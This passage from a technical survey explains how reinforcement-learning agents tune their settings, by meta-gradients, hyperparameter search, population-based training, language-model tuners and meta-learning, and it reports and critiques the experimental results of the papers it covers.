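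Agents that train deep networks on a stream of experience mostly set their step sizes by fixed rules instead. They use each experience once and then discard it, so one oversized step can do lasting damage. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) compares Adam, the standard optimiser, with two others that cap the step size when errors or recent gradients are large. *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning* (2026) picks each step size so that the update has an intended effect. These rules need no outer objective, but if the step size depends on the action, some actions get more weight than others in training the policy, which can change what the agent is optimising.

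*MetaOptimize* (Sharifnassab, Salehkaleybar and Sutton, 2024) scores a learning rate by a discounted sum of all future losses, to capture its delayed effects. These losses aren't known in advance, so the method waits until each one occurs and then attributes part of it to earlier settings, much as glow spreads a reward over earlier choices. IDBD is a special case of this method. With a discount factor of 0, the method becomes a simpler rule that uses only the next loss.

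### The meta-gradient for a learning target

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018) used derivatives to tune the discount factor γ and the trace parameter λ, which define what the agent learns. The method updates the agent on one stretch of experience, D, and evaluates the updated agent on the next stretch, D′.

The base level's update is

θ′ = θ + f(D, θ, η),

where η stands for γ and λ. The outer objective is a loss J′(D′, θ′, η′), calculated with fixed reference values η′ = (γ′, λ′). The chain rule gives the meta-gradient:

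dJ′/dη = (∂J′/∂θ′)(dθ′/dη).

The first factor is an ordinary gradient, which describes how the loss changes when the parameters move. The second describes how the parameters would have moved under different settings. Earlier updates also depended on η, so this second factor builds up over time:

dθ′/dη = (I + ∂f/∂θ)(dθ/dη) + ∂f/∂η,

where I is the identity matrix. In the example with a single estimate, f is α(y − w), so the first bracket is 1 − α. This is the factor by which IDBD's record h fades. In a network with a million parameters, however, the bracket is a table of a trillion numbers. Xu and colleagues therefore replaced it with a single number κ between 0 and 1 and kept a decaying trace z:

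z ← κz + ∂f/∂η

η ← η − μ(∂J′/∂θ′)z.

With κ = 0, the trace contains only the latest update. The team used this value in its large experiments, although such a short look-ahead can bias the settings.

The earlier example shows how the rule changes γ. The agent valued both the current state and the next one at 10 and, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, raised its estimate for the current state to 10.1. The discount factor multiplies the next state's value in the target, so the derivative of the new estimate with respect to γ is 0.1 × 10 = 1. If the agent later visits the state again and collects a return of 14 under γ′, the derivative of the squared error is −2 × (14 − 10.1) × 1 = −7.8, so γ should rise. If the return is 8, the derivative is +4.2, so γ should fall.

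The same principle works for a policy. The base level makes an action more probable when its return g exceeds the value estimate, and γ affects the size of that push because it affects g. Leaving out the terms for value and entropy, the chain rule gives

change in γ ∝ (∂g/∂γ) · A′ · (u · u′).

Here u and u′ are the directions in parameter space that make the first and second actions more probable. A′ is the second action's advantage, the amount by which its return under γ′ exceeded the value estimate. γ rises if a higher γ would have strengthened the update towards the first action and that stronger update would also have made a successful later action more probable. This generalizes the earlier product of two errors.

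Xu and colleagues first tested the method on a chain of ten steps. Odd-numbered states gave a small reward of 0.1, and even-numbered ones gave random rewards that averaged zero. The agent could learn a different γ for each state, and it learned high values for the odd states and low values for the even ones, where cutting the return short keeps noise out of the targets. Settings that varied by state gave no significant benefit in early Atari experiments, so the team used a single γ and λ for Atari.

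### Telling the value function which settings apply

Changing γ during training makes the values learned under the old γ inaccurate. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step, the value of its state is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.995. A network that has learned the first value therefore predicts half the correct value once γ reaches 0.995. Every action then seems much better than expected, and the policy update reinforces whatever the agent happens to do. The policy may also have specialised in the old returns.

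Xu and colleagues dealt with this by giving the current settings to the value and policy networks as an extra input. The networks then learn values and policies for a range of settings, so changing γ doesn't make everything they have learned obsolete, although the learning problem becomes slightly harder.

With γ′ = 0.995, an agent that learned γ and received the extra input reached a median of 267.9% of human level on 57 Atari games. Without the extra input, the same agent reached 183%, less than the 211.9% of an agent with γ fixed at 0.995.

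### What learning γ and λ achieved

The base agent was IMPALA, in which many copies of a game send experience to one central learner. Xu and colleagues trained it for 200 million frames per game, starting each game after a random number of idle moves. They tested it from these "no-op starts" and also from "human starts", which are positions that people had reached. The table gives median scores as percentages of human level. The column headings give the fixed γ, or γ′ if the agent learned γ.

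| Settings learned | Human starts, 0.99 | Human starts, 0.995 | No-op starts, 0.99 | No-op starts, 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144.4% | 211.9% | 191.8% | 257.1% |
| λ | 156.6% | 214.2% | 185.5% | 246.5% |
| γ | 233.2% | 267.9% | 280.9% | 275.5% |
| γ and λ | 221.6% | 292.9% | 242.6% | 287.6% |

Learning γ helped in every column, by between 18 and 89 percentage points. Learning λ was less reliable. Learning λ alone lowered the score in both columns with no-op starts. When the agent already learned γ, learning λ as well helped with γ′ = 0.995 but hurt with γ′ = 0.99. Tuning λ by hand had made no significant difference, so λ may have had too little effect on the score for the gradient to be useful.

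Fixed discount factors of 0.998 and 0.999 both did worse than 0.995. An agent that learned γ with the untuned γ′ of 0.99 still beat the best fixed value under both kinds of start, so the method did more than find a good constant. But the fixed agents had to use the same γ in all 57 games. A comparison with the best constant for each game would have shown how much of the gain came from changing γ during training.

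The choice of γ′ still mattered. For the agent that learned both settings, raising γ′ from 0.99 to 0.995 improved the median human-start score from 221.6% to 292.9%. The designers found 0.995 by searching over values, the kind of tuning that self-tuning is meant to replace.

Meta-gradients needed no extra experience, because each of two batches of data could be used to evaluate an update made on the other. However, they slowed the agent from about 20,000 steps per second to 13,000.

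### Tuning the whole loss

Zahavy and colleagues tuned nearly every setting in their training loss that has a useful derivative. Their agent, STAC, learns six settings: γ, λ, the weights of the value, policy and entropy terms, and a setting that controls how it corrects for outdated data.

IMPALA needs this correction because the copies that play the game use slightly older versions of the policy than the learner does. The learner multiplies its updates by the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. Very large ratios would make learning unstable, so IMPALA cuts them off at 1. STAC blends the cut-off ratio with the full one:

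weight = ℓ · min(1, ratio) + (1 − ℓ) · ratio.

With a ratio of 3, the weight is 1 at ℓ = 1 and 1.2 at ℓ = 0.9. The agent learned to keep ℓ near 1 early in training and lowered it towards the end, which made the correction more accurate but added noise.

The outer loss is IMPALA's original loss with fixed settings, plus a penalty of

KL(π_θ′, π_θ).

This term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It discourages settings that would change the policy a lot in one update. Varying its weight from 0 to 2 had only a minor effect on the results.

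STAC searches a limited range of loss weights, because each weight is the designers' value multiplied by a learned factor between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.99. The agent can therefore reduce its entropy bonus almost to nothing but can hardly raise it. This limit also offers some protection against a bias in the published algorithm, which computes the inner and outer losses on the same batch. As the example with a reused target showed, judging a step on the data that produced it favours larger steps.

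A second agent, STACX, adds two auxiliary heads, which are extra outputs with their own policies, value estimates and settings. They never choose the agent's actions and help only by training the layers that all three heads share. The outer loss evaluates them by how well the main head performs. The paper reports 21 tuned settings, although it lists six for each of the three heads, which makes 18.

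IMPALA's median score on the 57 Atari games was 243% of human level, and STACX reached 364%. The paper's abstract attributes this rise to STAC, but the body attributes it to STACX. This matters because auxiliary heads improved the score even with fixed settings, so self-tuning accounts for only part of the gain. Ablations that tuned only some of the settings provide better evidence for self-tuning. Both agents' scores rose consistently as the team tuned more settings.

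On simulated control tasks scored from 0 to 1,000, self-tuning raised the average score from 217 to 389 when the agent received measurements such as joint positions, and from 108 to 202 when it received images. With measurements, STACX did worse than STAC because it took time to reduce the influence of auxiliary tasks that did not help.

Zahavy and colleagues also varied the fixed discount factor and value weight in five Atari games. STACX beat IMPALA in 72% of the comparisons for the discount factor and 80% of those for the value weight. Poor values that hurt IMPALA also hurt STACX, but less. The settings also changed during training in ways no designer would have scheduled, but the team notes that this does not prove the changes themselves were useful.

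Their experiments also weaken the case for giving the networks the current settings as an input. Without that input, learning γ lowered the median only slightly, from 243% to 240%. STACX scored 364% without it and about 307% with it. The input seems to matter a lot for some agents and to harm others, and neither paper establishes why.

### Learning the entropy weight alone

In 2020, Yufei Wang and Tianwei Ni introduced Meta-SAC, a variant of soft actor-critic that tunes the temperature T with a meta-gradient instead of an entropy target. Meta-SAC updates the policy under the current T, scores the new policy by the estimated value of its preferred actions, and moves T along the derivative of that score with respect to T.

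The score has to leave out the entropy bonus. Otherwise the meta-level could inflate the score just by raising T, as it could by choosing its own discount factor.

Designers using Meta-SAC no longer have to guess the right target entropy, but the score depends on the agent's current value estimates. If the agent has never found a large reward, those estimates do not include it, so the derivative does not reflect the benefit of exploring to find it.

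### Learning the whole target

Tuning γ and λ still leaves the agent with a human-written formula for its value target. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2020) replaces that formula with a neural network, in a method called FRODO. The network takes in a stretch of experience, including rewards, discount factors and the agent's estimates of later values, and outputs the target towards which the agent moves its value estimate. After the agent makes five updates with these targets, a standard loss measures the result on new experience. FRODO differentiates this loss through all five updates with respect to the target network's weights, which are now the meta-parameters η.

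FRODO rediscovered some well-known ideas. In a simple game, the agent had to catch a falling pellet, but each update used only three steps of play. It learned to play perfectly, which requires using its own value estimates in place of later rewards. In another task, one of the rewards switched between 0 and −1 every 960 steps. FRODO's predictions were more accurate than those of ordinary temporal-difference learning with any of the six values of λ tested.

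On the 57 Atari games, FRODO learned more slowly than IMPALA at first and overtook it only late in a run of 16 billion frames, which is more than eight years of play at 60 frames per second. The delay is unsurprising because the agent must discover how to learn while it learns to play. Other researchers spread that work across many environments by learning one update rule from all of them.

FRODO also needed help from its designers. They added a penalty that encourages each target to equal the next reward plus the discounted next target:

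Gₜ ≈ rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁.

Without this penalty, performance dropped significantly and became less stable. It also dropped when the penalty's weight was ten times the chosen value of 0.1. A version in which the network produced the loss itself, instead of a target, did badly in all eight games used for the comparison. Xu and colleagues suggest that a learned loss can keep pushing predictions further away, whereas a learned target gives them a value to stop at.

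### Balancing imitation and improvement in 2026

*Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Choi and Hong, 2026) makes more targeted use of meta-gradients, in agents that learn from recorded behaviour and cannot try anything new. Such an agent may overestimate the value of actions that are rare in the recordings. A standard method, TD3+BC, therefore trains the policy to choose actions with high estimated values while staying close to the recorded ones. A coefficient c sets the balance, and a higher c lets the policy depart further from the recordings.

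TD3+BC uses a single policy both to choose the actions the agent finally takes and to supply the next action in the targets used to train the value estimates. Large changes to the policy may improve the agent's actions but destabilise the training of the value estimates. The new method, RAPO, uses a separate policy for each purpose and learns a separate c for each.

After every 20 updates of the value estimates, RAPO makes a trial update of both policies. It evaluates the result on a fresh batch, adjusts each c using the derivative of the outer loss, and discards the trial update. The outer loss for the acting policy falls as the estimated value improves, and rises when the slope of the value estimate changes quickly between the old action and the new one. The outer loss for the other policy penalises changes in the learning targets.

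Cho and colleagues compared several versions on 15 simulated robot tasks, with four runs for each.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 61.2 |
| Two policies, only the acting policy's c learned | 75.9 |
| Two policies, both coefficients fixed at the final values RAPO had learned | 78.4 |
| RAPO, both coefficients learned throughout | 83.0 |

The third version isolates the benefit of adjusting the coefficients during training by fixing them from the start at the values RAPO ended with. It gets 17.2 of RAPO's 21.8-point improvement over TD3+BC, so adjustment during training accounts for the remaining 4.6 points. The evidence for adjustment is strongest in the six maze tasks, where it raised the average from 62.9 to 70.0. In the other nine tasks, most of the difference came from a single task.

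RAPO's lead also depends on an outside search over three learning rates for the coefficients, with the best one kept for each task. With the lowest rate, 0.0003, in all 15 tasks, the reported averages for the two groups imply an overall score of about 78.1, no better than the fixed final values. In one task with a simulated hopping robot, the score fell from 111.0 at a rate of 0.0003 to 45.4 at 0.002.

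### Settings that gradients cannot reach

A meta-gradient exists only if a small change in the setting produces a small change in the update. Many settings cannot be changed by a small amount because they are whole numbers or choices between alternatives, such as the number of layers in a network, the batch size, the number of auxiliary heads or the learning algorithm itself.

An agent can sometimes learn a smooth substitute for a setting that is hard to differentiate. It cannot differentiate with respect to n, the number of observed rewards in its target, but it can differentiate with respect to λ, which blends the targets for all values of n. Similarly, STAC's ℓ is a smooth substitute for the point at which IMPALA cuts off large probability ratios. The cut-off itself is hard to learn because its derivative is often zero. For example, moving it from 1 to 1.01 has no effect on a ratio of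 0.8. When Zahavy and colleagues let STACX learn the cut-off as well as ℓ, its median score fell from 364% to 301%.

Other settings affect only which experience the agent collects. For example, the fraction ε of random actions affects what the agent tries, but it does not appear in the usual formula for updating on that experience. The derivative through the update is therefore zero, however important ε is to what the agent eventually learns. The same is true of a sampling temperature that is not part of the training loss. An entropy weight is different because it is part of the loss. To tune ε, the agent needs a method that compares outcomes, such as random perturbations or a bandit.

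In projective simulation, the weight update depends smoothly on the damping rate d and the glow decay rate k, and the agent's choice probabilities depend smoothly on the weights. In principle, a meta-gradient could therefore tune both rates without the two extra networks, provided its trace lasted long enough to connect a choice of k with a reward many steps later.

Even where a derivative exists, it describes only the effect of a small change. In the earlier choice between a small reward now and a larger one after ten steps, changing γ slightly from 0.5 hardly affects what the agent does, so a gradient estimated from a few noisy rewards could have either sign. A bandit whose options include 0.5 and 0.9 can try 0.9 directly.

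## Hyperparameter search from outside the agent

Hyperparameter search can tune any setting, including those that gradient methods cannot. It doesn't need derivatives or access to the agent's inner workings, but it needs many complete training runs.

### Grid, random and Bayesian search

Grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values. Five values for each of four settings make 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Because scores vary by chance, a careful designer might repeat each combination with ten random seeds, for a total of 6,250 runs, whereas an agent that tunes itself needs one lifetime. Each added setting multiplies the number of runs. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, point out that even three values for each of seven settings make 2,187 combinations.

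Random search draws each combination at random from chosen ranges. It usually beats a grid because only a few settings matter much in any one task. If only the learning rate matters, the grid of 625 combinations tests five learning rates, while 625 random draws test 625. A designer can also stop much sooner, because 59 draws have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of including at least one of the best 5% of combinations, however many settings there are. With ten seeds per combination, 59 draws take 590 runs.

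Neither method uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next combination. Bayesian optimisation does, by fitting a statistical model to the scores so far. For each untried combination, the model gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ. Barsce, Palombarini and Martínez (2018), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common rule, which picks the combination with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, f⁺:

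EI = (μ − f⁺)Φ(Z) + σφ(Z), with Z = (μ − f⁺)/σ.

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and φ is its density. Suppose the best score so far is 100. A combination with a predicted score of 102 and a standard deviation of 1 has an expected improvement of 2.0. One with a predicted score of 98 and a standard deviation of 10 has an expected improvement of 3.1, so the search tries it first, even though it will probably do worse.

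Barsce's team used this method to tune an agent in a gridworld, and the tuned agent clearly outperformed one with default settings. An earlier version had used most of its repeat runs on poor combinations of settings, so the team added a bandit to choose which combinations to repeat. The main drawback of Bayesian optimisation is that the runs largely have to happen one after another, because each choice depends on earlier results.

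Other searches save time by stopping poor runs early. For example, a search could train 27 combinations of settings for a ninth of the full length, continue the best nine to a third, and finish only the best three. This takes as much training as seven full runs. A tool called DEHB combines early stopping with an evolutionary search, which creates new combinations by varying good ones.

Many researchers still run a separate hyperparameter search for each task. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) reuses published settings for its comparison algorithms where they exist and work, and otherwise runs a Bayesian search for each task. Its own algorithm uses a discount factor of 0.99 in all 14 tasks with discrete actions, but values from 0.99 to 0.9999 in four tasks with continuous actions.

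### What complete runs buy

A search takes a lot of compute, but it tests each combination of settings fairly. Every run starts with an untrained agent in the same task, so differences in the final score come only from the settings and from chance. A self-tuning agent, by contrast, tries each new value after earlier values have already affected its learning, for better or worse. Because each run in a search is complete, its final score also reflects the settings' delayed effects.

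Chance can still mislead the designer. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that it is hard to estimate the maximum of a random quantity, such as the best performance an algorithm can reach. If all 625 combinations in the grid were equally good and their scores followed a bell curve, the best ten-seed average would still exceed the true average by about one standard deviation of a single run. In supervised learning, where programs learn from examples with known answers, designers can check their choice by repeatedly testing on held-out data (cross-validation), but reinforcement learning has no equally general method.

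Eimer's team measured how large this illusion can be. In Acrobot, a task in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, the settings that DEHB chose had an average score of 71 (lower is better) on the seed used for tuning and 341 on new seeds. For random search, the score rose from 78 to 137. Tuning on three seeds instead of one lowered random search's score on new seeds to 99 but made DEHB's slightly worse. The team therefore recommends reporting results only on seeds that were not used for tuning.

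Unequal tuning can also make one algorithm look better than another. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, studied several variants of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and concluded that some apparent improvements may come from greater reliance on tuning.

A search also can't make up for an unsuitable algorithm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) trained agents to control a setting of an evolutionary algorithm. An automatic search made PPO more stable, but none of the hyperparameter combinations tested produced an effective policy.

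### Copies that learn in parallel

Some methods fall between outside search and self-tuning: they train many agents at once and let the better ones pass on their settings. Eriksson, Capi and Doya (2003), in *Evolution of meta-parameters in reinforcement learning algorithm*, used a genetic algorithm to choose the learning rate and temperature for simulated foraging. Each generation of agents inherited settings but learned from scratch. The result was a set of fixed values, as in any other search.

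Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition* (OMPAC), let successful agents pass on what they had learned as well as their settings. OMPAC runs 12 copies of an agent with slightly different settings. After every 100 episodes, it keeps the best copy unchanged and fills the other 11 places in proportion to the copies' scores, so a good copy can fill several. Each setting in those 11 copies then has a 10% chance of a small random change. For a learning rate of 0.001, the standard deviation of this change is 0.00005.

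The outer objective is the game score. OMPAC raised the average score from 263 to 345 in a version of Tetris with only two kinds of piece, and from 4,900 to 9,000 in ordinary Tetris on a small board.

These comparisons favour OMPAC, because it could select among 12 copies while the fixed-setting scores are averages over separate runs. Compared with the best fixed run instead of the average, OMPAC's gain in the first game is only 8%, as the best of ten fixed runs scored 320. In the second game, the best of five fixed runs scored 5,300, so the gain is still 70%.

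OMPAC's settings also moved in different directions in different games. The trace parameter λ fell from 0.55 to below 0.2 in both versions of Tetris, but rose from 0.8 to about 0.9 in two of three Atari games. The method could recover from bad starting values. With γ fixed at 0.8 and a temperature that fell very slowly, agents in the two-piece version of Tetris averaged 3 points, while OMPAC started from about the same values and reached 270.

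*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind. In one version, every few million steps, each agent compares its recent scores with those of the others. An agent in the bottom 20% copies the weights and settings of a random agent in the top 20%, multiplies each setting by 0.8 or 1.2, and continues training. The whole process takes about as long as a single run but uses one computer per agent.

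Jaderberg's team compared the method with random search. On a set of 3D tasks, 40 agents trained with random search reached 93% of human performance, and 40 trained as a population reached 106%. On four Atari games, with 80 agents, random search reached 147% and population training reached 181%. Both methods used the same number of agents and training steps, so extra computing does not explain the gains.

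### Why populations find schedules

Each run in a search usually keeps its settings fixed, so the search finds the best constant values. Searching directly for a schedule would take far more computation, because a single setting with five possible values at each of ten stages has 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, possible schedules.

A population-based search selects settings one stage at a time. Copied agents keep their weights, so the next comparison shows which settings work best from that point on. A high learning rate may work best early in training and a low one later. The successive settings of the final winner and its ancestors form a schedule that nobody set in advance. In Jaderberg's experiments, the learning rate fell during training on some tasks. Agents trained from the start with the population's final settings did worse than the population.

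A hyperparameter schedule that works for one agent may not work for another. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) replayed the best schedules with new starting weights and seeds. In reinforcement learning, performance and stability both dropped, whereas in image classification a replayed schedule usually works about as well as the original. The paper suggests that in reinforcement learning, population based training may be better seen as a way to train weights than as a way to find settings.

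### Why populations can be greedy

Population-based training selects agents by their current scores, which don't measure how well they will do later. Lowering the learning rate often improves the score at once because the agent stops fluctuating around the best solution it has found, but it also makes the agent slower to find a better one. Ten successive cuts of 20% reduce a learning rate by 89%. If selection happens every million steps, all ten cuts can occur in the first 1% of a billion-step run.

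*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this problem with 32 agents that tuned their learning rate and entropy weight on simulated robot tasks. The table gives average scores over seven repetitions, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. The last column shows the paper's method.

| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | Population, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | Population, 1 billion | Several frequencies, 1 billion |
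|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

In Walker2D, the ordinary population led after 50 million steps and then hardly improved, while random search more than doubled its score. Selecting less often would make a population less greedy, but poor agents would survive longer. Doulazmi's team therefore used four groups of eight agents, with selection every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps depending on the group. Agents could copy both weights and settings from a slower group but only weights from a faster one, which kept the fast group's shrunken learning rates from spreading.

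Part of a population's advantage comes from copying the weights of agents that did well by luck. When Doulazmi's team fixed every setting and let agents copy only weights, the ordinary population still beat 32 independent agents in HalfCheetah and Walker2D. It did worse in both tasks when it also tuned the settings, starting from random values. But copying weights also makes the agents more alike, and in some tasks the population did worse than independent agents even with fixed settings.

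### A population of language models

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to models that learn from problems with checkable answers. Scores on such problems are noisy, so an agent copies another only if it has fallen far behind. If the gap is smaller, it keeps its weights and changes only its settings. The team also compares agents after equal computing time, because some settings make each training step much slower.

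In a test on logic puzzles, eight models were trained with each method for 66 hours per model. The table gives accuracy near the end of training.

| Starting settings | Measure | Independent models | Copying only | Copying and changing settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned by hand | Average of eight | 75.40% | 77.73% | 77.59% |
| Tuned by hand | Best model | 78.00% | 77.76% | 78.12% |
| Poor | Average of eight | 40.87% | 70.07% | 76.40% |
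| Poor | Best model | 45.86% | 70.47% | 76.74% |

When it started from well-tuned settings, the population raised the average but hardly improved the best model, which is the one a developer would normally keep. It nearly matched the result of hand-tuning when it started from poor settings. Copying alone accounted for about four fifths of that recovery, and changing the settings accounted for the rest.

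On another set of problems, the team trained new models with the population's final settings held fixed. These models did better than models with the original settings but not as well as the population, so better fixed settings explain only part of the gain.

### How sensitive agents are and which search works best

Eimer and colleagues varied up to 11 settings in three common algorithms. In 126 tests of a single setting, the worst value scored within one standard deviation of the best only seven times. One or two settings usually mattered most, but which ones differed between tasks. For PPO, the most important setting was the learning rate in Acrobot and λ in a small gridworld. Scores mostly changed smoothly as a setting moved away from its best value. Good combinations also tended to do well early, which favours searches that stop poor runs early.

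In Omi and colleagues' runs on recorded behaviour, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm on Atari games. On continuous-control tasks, tuning only the learning rate and a few other standard settings could miss the main source of variation.

Eimer's team also compared search methods with budgets of 16 and 64 full runs. The table gives average ranks (1 is best) on three video games. PB2 and BGT are population methods that use a statistical model to choose new settings.

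| Method | 16 runs | 64 runs |
|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Hand-tuned settings (810 runs) | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| PB2 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Random search | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| BGT | 3.8 | 2.7 |

DEHB also ranked ahead of the recommended settings on three robot tasks at both budgets. It is the best supported choice for a small budget, although three games are too few for small differences in rank to be reliable. The two population methods may need more agents or longer runs. In simpler tasks with many settings to tune, PB2 usually changed the settings at most once during training, so a population does not always produce a useful schedule.

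Comparisons of this kind take a lot of compute. *ARLBench* (Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues, 2024) provides a selection of tasks that reduces the compute needed, along with a large dataset of how performance varies with the settings.

### Language models as tuners

A language model can also propose the next settings to try. It can read the task's code and training records, whereas an ordinary search uses only scores. In *Agent²* (Wei, Shan and colleagues, 2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 designs complete reinforcement-learning agents. The model chooses the algorithm, network and settings, then revises them after reading a summary of the training results. It also redefines the agent's observations, available actions and rewards.

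With PPO, its agent scored 3,831.9 on the simulated Ant robot, compared with 2,810.7 for the default version. With soft actor-critic on Humanoid, it scored 6,788.0, compared with 4,682.8 for the default. The largest gain, from 547.8 to 5,425.5 on Humanoid with another algorithm, is mostly due to an unsuitable default. On Hopper with PPO, the default scored slightly higher (3,450.1 compared with 3,444.6). Since the baselines were untuned and the model changed much more than the settings, these results do not show that it searches better than a tool such as DEHB. *AgentHPOBench* (2026) is a benchmark that tests language-model agents specifically as tuners.

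Other systems intervene during training. In *AutoRL* (2026), several specialised agents supervised the reinforcement learning of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Within 273 training steps, the model reached 41.58% accuracy on reasoning problems, compared with 32.11% when a general coding agent supervised it. The specialised agents made 20 changes and withdrew four, while the general agent made six and withdrew three. The specialised agents also looked for faults in the answer-checking program and the reference answers that changing the learning rate could not fix. They never returned to an earlier saved version of the model, so all their changes took place within one training run.

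Letting a language-model agent make a population's decisions is not yet dependable. When Xu, Petrenko and colleagues tried it, the results depended heavily on the prompt, the choice of agent and how the possible changes were described.

### Comparing the three approaches

A search is worthwhile when many later agents will use the same settings, because the computation it takes is spread over all of them. Training a population of agents suits a long run in simulation, where copying the agent and its environment is easy. A single physical robot that has to keep working can only tune itself.

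| | Outside search | Population | Self-tuning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of lifetimes | From about 16 to several thousand | 8 to 80 in parallel in the experiments described | One |
| Feedback | Final scores, or early scores when a search stops poor runs | Scores compared at intervals during training | Rewards or losses during the agent's own life |
| Kinds of setting | Any, including the algorithm and network size | Numbers and choices that can change during training; network size needs extra machinery | Smooth settings for meta-gradients; a short menu for bandits |
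| Ability to follow change | None once the settings are fixed, apart from a preset schedule | Good while the population keeps training, but biased towards quick gains | Continuous, if changes are slow enough for the agent to judge its settings |

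## Learning to learn across many tasks

Self-tuning agents and hyperparameter searches look for settings that suit one task, whereas classical meta-learning trains a learner on many related tasks so that it can learn the next one quickly. Harry Harlow studied the same effect in monkeys in the 1940s. He gave them a long series of problems, each with food under one of two new objects. The monkeys needed many tries at first, but after hundreds of problems one try was usually enough, because they had learned how such problems work.

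*Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) describes the general scheme. Designers start with a distribution of tasks, such as mazes with different layouts. An inner learner adapts to one task at a time with a little experience, starting from knowledge shared across all the tasks. An outer learner measures how well the inner learner does after adapting and changes the shared knowledge to improve the average result. The designers then fix the shared knowledge and test it on held-out tasks.

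### A learned starting point

The shared knowledge can be a set of starting parameters θ₀. Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced this approach in 2017 as model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML. For each task i with loss Lᵢ, the inner learner takes an ordinary gradient step:

θᵢ′ = θ₀ − α∇Lᵢ(θ₀).

The outer learner then moves the starting point to reduce the losses after that step:

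θ₀ ← θ₀ − μ∇Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′).

The second gradient is taken with respect to θ₀, so it passes through the inner update, as a single-lifetime meta-gradient does.

The best starting point for learning can be far from the best compromise between tasks. Suppose two tasks share one parameter w and have losses 5w² and ½(w − 10)². Without adaptation, the best compromise is w ≈ 0.9. But with a step size of α = 0.1, one gradient step solves the first task from any starting point, while in the second it covers only a tenth of the distance to 10. MAML therefore starts at 10, where the second task is already solved and the first takes one step.

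### A network whose activity does the learning

In 2016 two teams, one led by Yan Duan and the other by Jane Wang, put the inner learner inside a recurrent neural network, a network whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next. Duan's team called the method RL². At each step the network receives its last action, the resulting reward and any new observation. Its activity persists throughout a task and resets when a new one begins.

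An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights over thousands of tasks, and the designers then freeze them. The network can still adapt to a new task because the weights encode a learning algorithm. Past actions and rewards change the network's activity, which stores what the agent has learned about the current task and affects its next choice.

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of what such a network can learn. A biologist wants to predict the length of the next insect of a newly discovered species. Species' average lengths have a mean of 10 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. Binz and colleagues trained a recurrent network on many simulated species, rewarding accurate predictions. Its predictions came to resemble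 those of Bayesian inference, the optimal method when these assumptions hold. The researchers know of no theorem guaranteeing that training will find this solution, but in practice it often comes close.

### A learning rate that appears nowhere in the network

The optimal predictions in the insect example amount to a running estimate whose learning rate falls with each observation. The biologist starts at 10 cm and sees insects of 16, 12 and 15 cm:

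| Insect | Observed length | Implied learning rate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 cm | 0.69 | 14.2 cm |
| 2 | 12 cm | 0.41 | 13.3 cm |
| 3 | 15 cm | 0.29 | 13.8 cm |

A network that makes these predictions behaves as if it were lowering a learning rate on a schedule, although it has no explicit learning rate. If the average drifted by about 1 cm between observations, the best rate would settle near 0.39 instead of shrinking towards zero, and a network trained on drifting averages would have to behave as if its rate did the same.

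In 2018, Wang and colleagues reported this kind of adjustment in a network with 48 recurrent units. They trained it on choices whose odds reversed often in some periods and rarely in others. The network learned faster in the volatile periods, and some of its units tracked how volatile the task was. When the team suppressed the two units that tracked volatility most closely, the network's measured learning rate fell, so those units were acting as a learning-rate setting even though nobody had designed them to.

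Exploration can arise in the same way. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, trained recurrent agents in small mazes with a small nearby reward that never moved and larger ones whose locations changed between lifetimes. Agents trained for long lifetimes first searched for the large rewards. After finding the largest one, they took a shorter route to it and stopped exploring. When too little time remained for another trip, they went to the small reward instead. The agent has no temperature setting, though an observer could describe its behavior as if it had one that depended on past rewards and the time left.

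### When it is better not to adapt

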